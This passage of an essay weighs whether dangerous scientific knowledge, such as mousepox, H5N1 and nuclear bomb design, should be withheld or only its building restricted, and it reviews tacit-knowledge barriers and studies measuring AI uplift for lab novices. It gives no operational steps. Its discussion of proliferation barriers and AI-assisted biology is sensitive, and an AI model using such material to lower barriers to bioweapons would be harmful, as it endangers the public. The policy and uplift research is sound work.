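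In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would show how to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government thought publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts also valued the paper because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues think publication needed a stronger justification than usual, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation and the paper supplied a large part of what an attacker would need, though they do not say it should have stayed secret.

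Lewis and colleagues lean towards disclosure in a case from 2013, when researchers announced what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment was developed. This seemed responsible, but it also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so the secrecy had helped to prolong a false alarm. Even if the finding had been right, Lewis and colleagues think the toxin would have been a weapon of terror rather than a cause of global catastrophe, so at least limited disclosure may have been better.

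The H5N1 bird flu experiments are harder to judge. Of 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003, 454 had died. Publishing the mutations that let the virus spread between ferrets would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic, but it would also help those watching for the same mutations in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking of nature as one of the "bad actors" that secrecy would help, because the virus would be harder to monitor.

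Lewis and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from these cases. Researchers should try to anticipate hazards before they start work, when they still have choices. They should work out how much a result would help good and bad actors beyond what both can already find. They should disclose it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage, which may mean checking who gets access or not pointing out how someone could misuse it. If a weapon requires several discoveries, the hardest one deserves the most protection. It may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written accounts do not convey.

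### Foreseeing danger

This advice assumes that researchers can recognise a hazard, but they often can't, and a harmless result may become dangerous later. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that when scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could yet build a virus from a genome sequence. DNA synthesis has since become cheap, and nobody can reliably withdraw the genome.

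Some prediction is possible, though, as Douglas argued in reply to the isolationists. Other scientists at the mousepox researchers' institution said the result was foreseeable. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider where technology is heading as well as what it can do now. With the smallpox genome, that would have meant asking whether DNA synthesis was likely to get cheaper.

They also argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose analysts expect a publication to cause 1,000 deaths but think the true number could equally well be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 100 and 10,000 is 5,050, about five times the original estimate. But the same arithmetic applies to benefits, since a discovery may also save ten times as many lives as expected. Uncertainty therefore favours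 withholding only when the worst harm is much greater than the best benefit, or when the harm would be irreversible.

Kitcher, by contrast, would have scientists give up a line of research only when its bad consequences are clear. His rule makes sense for most research, where people can recover from a mistake. Lewis and colleagues have the better rule for possible catastrophes, because withholding a method, unlike publishing it, can be reversed. They add that anything that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. So uncertainty is also a reason to keep investigating, if the investigation is not itself too dangerous.

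### Indiscriminate caution

People who follow the cautious rule may start to see hazards everywhere. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) concludes that fears about the misuse of synthetic biology were generally exaggerated and drew policymakers towards measures that do little for security on their own. Crawford and colleagues, who take information hazards seriously, complain that people worried about biological risks shut down discussions even of information that is already public. Avoiding these discussions can leave defenders unprepared for attacks their enemies have already thought of.

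Withholding knowledge also removes an informal safety check. Crawford and colleagues recount that in 1972 a graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard of the plan and reminded her supervisor that the virus causes tumours in small animals. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until then. If the student had kept quiet for fear of spreading a hazard, the warning might never have come.

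Supporters of withholding can accept all of this and argue for narrower restrictions. Lewis and colleagues would count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. Repeating a well-known fact would rarely meet that standard, but a new method that removed the main obstacle to making a pandemic germ probably would.

### Reasons that nobody can publish

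Even when a restriction is narrow, people who want to withhold a method often cannot fully explain why, because the best evidence that it is dangerous is the method itself. Szilard faces this problem in Bostrom's story. Crawford and colleagues describe how calling "Info hazard!" ends a discussion when the reasons may be hazardous too. Outsiders then cannot tell a real danger from a mistake, or from an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Lewis and colleagues note that a late argument over secrecy is particularly risky, because it draws attention to the information and bad actors can learn from it which methods the experts fear.

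One remedy is to let independent experts examine the method in private. The botulinum researchers' mistake came to light because other laboratories received samples, which did not require publishing the sequence. The holders of a secret can also agree on general principles for withholding before a hard case arises, as Crawford and colleagues want, so that others can at least judge the rule. They can also set a date for reconsidering each decision.

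Telling a few people in confidence is also risky, because they may use the secret in ways the discoverer didn't intend. The real Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein that a nuclear bomb was possible, and together they wrote to President Roosevelt. After further prompting from the British, the US government set out to build the bomb as quickly as it could. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the project, exploded its own four years after the war. An independent reviewer should therefore have no use for the weapon, which rules out many of the governments that most want to know about it.

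Secrecy without any outside check is also hard to maintain, because each additional person who knows a secret and could publish it alone makes it more likely that someone will (a problem called the unilateralist's curse). In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published the rough mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were then thought to know. According to Douglas and Savulescu, the magazine argued that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping more countries get the bomb. The magazine may have misjudged that risk, but future publishers would have less of an excuse to reveal secrets if officials let independent experts examine the reasons for keeping them.

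## The case for learning freely but not building

People who withhold knowledge have to keep it from everyone who might misuse it, and a single magazine article can reveal what several governments have kept secret. An alternative is to leave the knowledge open and restrict what people make with it. Biologists could study mirror cells, for example, but not make one. This would preserve most of what Mill and Merton valued in open discussion. It might also be easier to enforce, because building usually takes more materials, equipment and staff than learning does.

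### Why a builder owes a justification

The argument for restricting building runs as follows:

1. Being able to build something is neither a reason to build it nor permission to build it.
2. Building some things exposes people to grave danger without their consent.
3. Nobody could undo some of the harm that might follow.
4. Anyone who exposes others to grave and irreversible harm without their consent owes them a justification.
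5. Anyone who wants to build such a thing therefore owes a justification, and being able to build it does not provide one.

A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning ought to help because the child needs it. The ability to swim can look like the reason, since someone who can't swim has no duty to jump in. But ability only determines who can act on the child's need, so a strong swimmer has no duty to jump in when nobody is drowning.

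A follower of Mill might object that people don't need permission for acts that harm nobody else, and that building most inventions is such an act. Nobody has to justify building a better bicycle, but that is because it threatens hardly anyone, not because its maker knows how to build it.

The premise about consent needs a limit, because nobody could live by a rule that required everyone's consent to every risk. Drivers, airlines and power stations all endanger strangers who never agreed to it. But those risks are fairly small, and most of the people who bear them also benefit. A society that dislikes the results can also change its rules, whereas it might not survive a mirror bacterium that took hold in the soil.

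The argument allows building but puts the burden of proof on the builder, who may be able to meet it by pointing to large benefits. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a hostile commentary on an essay discussed below, asks whether people would really give up extra years of healthy life to slightly reduce the chance of a technological nightmare. Some would not, and their preference counts, but they cannot accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

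### Sliding from "can" to "ought"

People may act as if we ought to do whatever we can, though hardly anyone says so. Hasan Ozbekhan, a planning theorist, made this complaint in *The triumph of technology* (1967), ironically subtitled "'can' implies 'ought'". The subtitle reverses philosophers' usual principle that "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan thought that in a society in awe of technology, planners start to treat something as a goal once engineers report that it is feasible. He wanted planners to settle first what is worth having and then ask how much of it is feasible.

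Oppenheimer's remark about doing whatever is "technically sweet" describes this slide among physicists. He made it at his 1954 security clearance hearing, while explaining how his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. In late 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee that advised against developing this far more powerful weapon. In the hearing extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first says that the committee opposed the bomb only "at that time", then agrees that he had signed an annex saying that it "should never be produced".

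By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that if the committee had known of it in 1949, he could not imagine its report having the same tone. This change of view was partly reasonable. The earlier design looked unlikely to work, and making its fuel would have cut the supply of plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. A better design could answer those practical objections. But the annex had said "never", and its moral objection to killing so many people applied equally to the new design. If learning that the bomb would work also weakened Oppenheimer's moral objection, he was treating the ability to build it as part of the case for building it. He did, however, have a motive to play down his earlier opposition, since his accusers were using it against him.

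The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a principle that would keep people from moving automatically from learning how to build something to building it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older ethics mostly dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time. Modern technology can affect everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot agree to a danger or complain about it. Jonas thought that some experiments already have such effects. He therefore proposed a duty to act only in ways that allow genuine human life on Earth to continue. Where forecasts conflict, he would give the bad one more weight than the good one. He also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however large the possible benefit.

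Jonas's rule is clear when a builder hopes for some improvement but risks a catastrophe. It helps much less when not building could also end in catastrophe, as when physicists feared that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb.

### A justification that expired

That fear led the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat to join the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, Rotblat recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves remarked at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Thousands of Russian soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany.

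Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. According to The New York Review of Books, he said he decided to leave because of evidence that an American intelligence team had gathered in Strasbourg. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

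Rotblat also described why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues expected the bomb to end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Ending the war quickly is at least the right kind of justification for building the bomb, because it might save lives, though it may not have been good enough. Curiosity is a reason to investigate, but by 1945 the physicists could satisfy it only by building a bomb and exploding it. People who think that scientists should be free to learn but not to build would have had to tell them to leave their curiosity unsatisfied.

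Rotblat didn't claim to be a better judge than his colleagues. Forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their ideas of morality once a war begins. His case suggests that builders should decide in advance what would make them stop, while they can still think calmly.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which his former colleagues tested about seven months later. Someone in his position might wonder whether leaving was worthwhile. People who make the replaceability argument use that doubt as an excuse to take part, reasoning that someone else will do the work anyway.

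Bernard Williams gave the argument a famous test case in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with fellow philosopher J. J. C. Smart. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. This is partly why the older man wants George to take the job.

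Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams thinks they would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that idea is true, the rival's plans determine what George must do with his own life. Williams finds it absurd to ask someone to set aside the convictions he has built his life on whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome. George would no longer be acting on what he believes, and in that sense the demand attacks his integrity. This objection does not depend on the job making George miserable. Utilitarians could count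 that misery as one more harm, and could add that it is irrational, because by their standards George would have done the right thing.

Jonathan Glover was less impressed by this reply. His paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) also begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover points out that if the scientist's excuse were always good, almost any job would be acceptable, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. But he thinks people who judge acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to refute.

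Glover worries that when people refuse in order to keep their hands clean, others may suffer for it. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover also thinks that we confuse judging a person's character with judging their decision. We can admire the character of someone who refuses to take part in evil and still think that refusing was the wrong decision in this case.

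Williams explains why George may refuse the job without being merely squeamish. He does less to show why the people the weapons might kill should want George to refuse, if a more zealous chemist will take his place.

### Counting all the consequences

Glover himself replies to the scientist that refusing has more consequences than it seems. The scientist could look for more useful research, which a rival who cares less about the public good might not do. Turning down the job on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rival who missed out on the job would only grumble about the shortage of jobs. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit of deceiving may spread.

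The mathematician Norbert Wiener used a refusal to put the moral question before his colleagues. After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of an old paper. According to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, Wiener refused, although he admitted that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with some effort. He then sent his reply to *The Atlantic Monthly* so that other scientists could think about what they would do. Rotblat could not explain his decision to colleagues, because security officials threatened to arrest him if he told them why he was leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

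Glover admits that these side effects will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence on anyone and no useful research to turn to. In such a case, Glover thinks the consequences could favour taking the job.

People on large projects often add that their own share of the work is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, they return and each take one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, though the villagers again have nothing to eat. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, so each bandit has in effect stolen one lunch.

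This deals with the excuse that a contribution is small, but not with the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. If a substitute is waiting for every bandit who stays at home, the villagers lose their lunch whatever any one bandit decides.

Another common answer is to ask what would happen if everyone refused. Glover thinks this doesn't help. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a proper description of the act must mention that a qualified replacement is waiting. With that included, asking what would happen if everyone in that position took the job gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. Ignoring what others will do changes the answer, but acting on that answer can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be the only one without weapons.

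The excuse that someone else will build it anyway treats other people's choices as fixed, but scientists who can talk to one another may be able to change those choices. If enough qualified people agree to refuse, there may be no one left to build it.

### Timing and probability

Even if someone else would eventually build a dangerous machine, building it sooner can add risk. Suppose the machine would carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year it existed, and a rival would build it three years from now. A company that builds it today adds a risk of almost 3 per cent over those years, and defenders lose three years to prepare. In George's case, taking the job would delay the research, because his rival would finish it sooner.

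People are also rarely certain what their rivals will do. If a device has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, it causes 10,000 deaths on average. A builder who is 90 per cent sure that someone else would otherwise build it still adds a tenth of those deaths, or 1,000 on average. When the possible harm is very large, even a small chance that nobody else would have gone ahead matters a great deal.

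Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that filling one job sets off a chain of further moves, so comparing a worker only with the next candidate gives the wrong answer. If George takes the job, for example, his zealous rival may go to another weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the rival may take it and leave a harmless job that someone else then fills. The total effect depends on the whole chain, which George can hardly predict.

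### When the excuse works

The philosopher William MacAskill defended a version of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines that Sophie could earn a high salary as an engineer at a petrochemical company and give much of it to charity. If she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and probably cause at least as much pollution. By accepting, she makes nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations.

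Some jobs are harder to defend because the worker would harm different people than a replacement would. MacAskill accepts such a job only if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker either does less harm than the replacement would or produces a benefit that greatly exceeds the harm. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis during the Second World War, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

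MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He later became more cautious about harmful work in general, concluding in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

The replaceability argument can therefore succeed, but only under demanding conditions:

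- A replacement is almost certain, and would do at least as much harm at least as soon.
- Taking part keeps the replacement out, so that it does not simply add another builder.
- Refusing would do little good in other ways, such as persuading colleagues to refuse.
- The people at risk are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, or the benefits greatly outweigh a harm that nobody intends.

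Schindler's case comes close to meeting all of these conditions. George's may too, because Williams wrote the story that way. Anyone who still wants George to refuse has to argue from integrity. Real scientists know much less about their rivals than George does, and they are likely to overestimate how replaceable they are when a salary or an exciting problem depends on the answer.

Glover saw that the argument could be dangerous if many people believed it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, explains that the worry is that people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover replies that a moral principle can be right even if it is best kept among the few people who would apply it properly. This reply may be adequate for a decision about whether to vote, but it is a poor one when the decision endangers the public, because the people at risk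 cannot examine a justification that the builder keeps private.

Even where the argument succeeds, it excuses only the person, not the project. George's reasoning starts from the belief that the laboratory should not exist, so the director cannot use the same reasoning to justify the laboratory.

Governments face a different problem. The physicist Luis Alvarez testified at Oppenheimer's hearing, in remarks Time also printed, that the overpowering reason to build the hydrogen bomb was fear of what would happen otherwise. Americans might wake up one day, he said, to pictures of such an explosion off the coast of Siberia. This differs from the replaceability argument because George would keep his rival out of the job by taking it, whereas an American bomb would not take the place of a Soviet one. Alvarez needed to show that the world, or at least the United States, would be safer with two hydrogen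 powers than with one. Perhaps it would have been, since each could deter the other, but that claim needs its own evidence. The distinction between replacing a rival and joining one also matters for companies and countries racing to build advanced AI.

### Will people build whatever they can?

Replaceability is sometimes part of a larger claim, that people will eventually build anything they are able to build. It came up in a dispute over a 2000 Wired essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried that the products of genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might be able to copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the technologies that are too dangerous to develop. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable, and in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he preferred ethical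 guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.

Nobody can refute the claim in its broadest form, because its defenders can always say that an unbuilt thing will be built later. A more useful version is that people soon build whatever becomes feasible, even if many others object. The history of nuclear weapons supports this version. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. About three months after Oppenheimer's committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, President Truman ordered work on it to continue. Joy notes that by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

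Human cloning is evidence that learning how to do something does not inevitably lead to doing it. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult sheep's cell in 1996. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Many countries prohibit the attempt, and most scientists think it would be unsafe for the child.

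Restraint is fairly easy in this case, however. Cloning a person would bring no military advantage and little profit, and couples who want children usually have better options. It is also not certain that anyone could do it reliably. In a related case, a gathering of leading scientists in 2015 called it irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos. That norm probably kept many researchers from trying, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

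Biological weapons are a harder test because several countries had wanted them. The United States had been developing them for more than 25 years when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks but allowed research on defences such as vaccines to continue. This may be the closest a major power has come to learning without building.

Joy calls Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example" of relinquishment, and explains it by self-interest. Creating such weapons would take enormous effort, but hostile states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would have been doing the hardest part of its enemies' work. Nixon also had less to lose by giving them up, because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that germs would be of much use in battle. A government with more to lose might have decided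 differently.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme earlier.

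An American who said in 1969 that someone else would build these weapons would therefore have been right. But an American programme would not have replaced the Soviet one, and it might have given Soviet scientists more to copy, so the United States still had a good reason to stop. It was wrong only if it assumed that the Soviet Union had stopped too.

These cases suggest that people do not always build what they can. They also suggest that restraint lasts when a technology offers little advantage or has a good substitute, and when others can detect cheating. Restraint is much less reliable when a rival could gain by building in secret.

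### When the last step is short

Joy did not think a ban on building would be enough. He wanted to limit dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which puts him partly on the side of those who would withhold it. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and are hard to test in secret, because other countries can measure the radioactivity. Joy feared that self-copying technologies would offer no such protection. People can copy ideas freely, and the final breakthrough might come suddenly, without a project on the scale of Los Alamos. Inspectors would also struggle to tell forbidden work from permitted work, because companies would be using much the same techniques for ordinary products.

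Rotblat had reached a similar conclusion from his own experience. The bomb convinced him that even pure research soon leads to applications, so he spent the rest of his scientific career applying nuclear physics to medicine, where he could be confident it would do good. If he and Joy are right, people can safely learn without limits only where making a dangerous thing is still difficult for those who know how.

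## Is knowing how enough to build the thing?

Withholding a method protects people only if the method is what a would-be builder lacks. Someone who already understands bombs but has no plutonium gains little from another paper on bombs, so keeping the paper secret hinders science and adds almost no safety. People who want knowledge to stay open often argue this way. The case for letting people learn but not build also depends on knowledge alone being insufficient.

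### What instructions leave out

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and pass it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. In a newspaper article on their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they give the example of riding a bicycle, which most of us can do but few can explain. Science also depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has only read about a delicate experiment will fail at first, and even an experienced scientist sometimes needs a colleague to demonstrate it.

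Some kinds of tacit knowledge take much longer to learn than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that tries to reduce biological risks, distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, manual skill, and knowledge spread across a team. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. Unwritten judgement is probably the least dependable barrier, since a single expert could write it down.

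### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test how far explicit knowledge alone could take someone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. France had become the fourth nuclear power four years earlier, and American analysts worried that an unknown "Nth" country might be next.

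The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has released much of the surviving material on the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

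The work took nearly three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected, though the physicists put in only about three person-years between them. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about how appealing the problem was and more about quick results. The final design seems to have been detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The finished bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck. Dobson and Selden didn't learn that it would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of Hiroshima's.

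This is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design could not stop a determined government. But the designers were not typical. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and could read two decades of later research on explosives and reactors. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report has a section on possible security leaks they noticed there and in print. Censors have blacked out the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

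More importantly, nobody built the bomb. The report put the cost of the plants needed to make its plutonium at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred salaries. A government would still have had to make and assemble the components. The physicists were confident that their design needed no test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Even a well-read team could learn some things only by building and detonating a device.

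### Why copying a bomb took years

Frank also doubted that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding is much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi reached a similar conclusion from historical records and interviews with weapons designers.

The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe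 and had Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years to copy the bomb, a little more time than the Americans had spent inventing it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If everyone stopped designing them and the last experienced designers died without training successors, the textbooks would remain, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of the craft. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Computer simulations would not fully replace their skill, and the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs still required human judgement. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on this idea, treating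 the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

The historical cases don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their claim is compatible with the Livermore result, because three clever people can produce a workable design, but a country still needs a large organisation to turn it into a weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what such a country needs: uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a big construction project.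 Keeping designs secret affects very few of these requirements.

### Disappointing biological weapons programmes

Making biological weapons takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, according to the physician Amesh Adalja, who credits the point to a book by Kathleen Vogel. He warned audiences about this, but he also used to tell them, more or less, that biological weapons seem easier to make than nuclear ones because germs reproduce themselves and need no reactor. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) recalls that someone would almost always ask why, if it was so easy, nobody had carried out a large-scale attack. He never found his own answers satisfactory, and he says he had not appreciated how much the usual story left out until he read Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

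Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and also studied the programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The book concludes that bioweapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely perform as hoped, however much their makers spend. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a programme depends heavily on specialists. Experience with peaceful uses of the same organisms does not easily transfer to weapons work, according to a summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley from George Mason University (2024).

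Specialists are not enough if they cannot learn from one another. The organisational lessons, according to an online *Book review*, are that people need incentives to do the work well, ideas have to move between groups, and those responsible for one stage should work closely with those responsible for the next. Weapons programmes tend to do badly at this because they are secret. In a 2012 article with the same main title as the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge within it, and that this constrained small programmes such as Aum's and South Africa's as well as large ones. Aum had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used nerve gas, a chemical weapon rather than a biological one.

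This history supports restrictions on building. A ban that fails to stop a programme may still force it into hiding, where its scientists will learn more slowly because they can't hire openly, attend conferences or ask outsiders for help.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is less reassuring about the most dangerous organisms, because it judges programmes by what their governments wanted, usually a reliable military weapon. Someone hoping to start a pandemic might need only one success. The Soviet programme disappointed its sponsors but still accidentally killed people in Sverdlovsk. The programmes also date from before DNA synthesis became cheap, and long before anyone could ask an AI model what had gone wrong with an experiment.

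### Testing whether AI can supply the skill

An AI model can answer a confused beginner's questions, which a manual can't, and it may have absorbed a lot of advice that experts left scattered across papers and forums. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expected little from such tools, because using them requires new expertise. Researchers have tried to settle the matter by measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without one.

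In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study that asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt, but its count of the second attempts gives the internet group a total of only two. Groups of five are too small to prove anything, and experts helped volunteers who got stuck. The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

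A much larger trial followed that summer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

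The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

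Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. About 69 per cent of the AI group learned to keep human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

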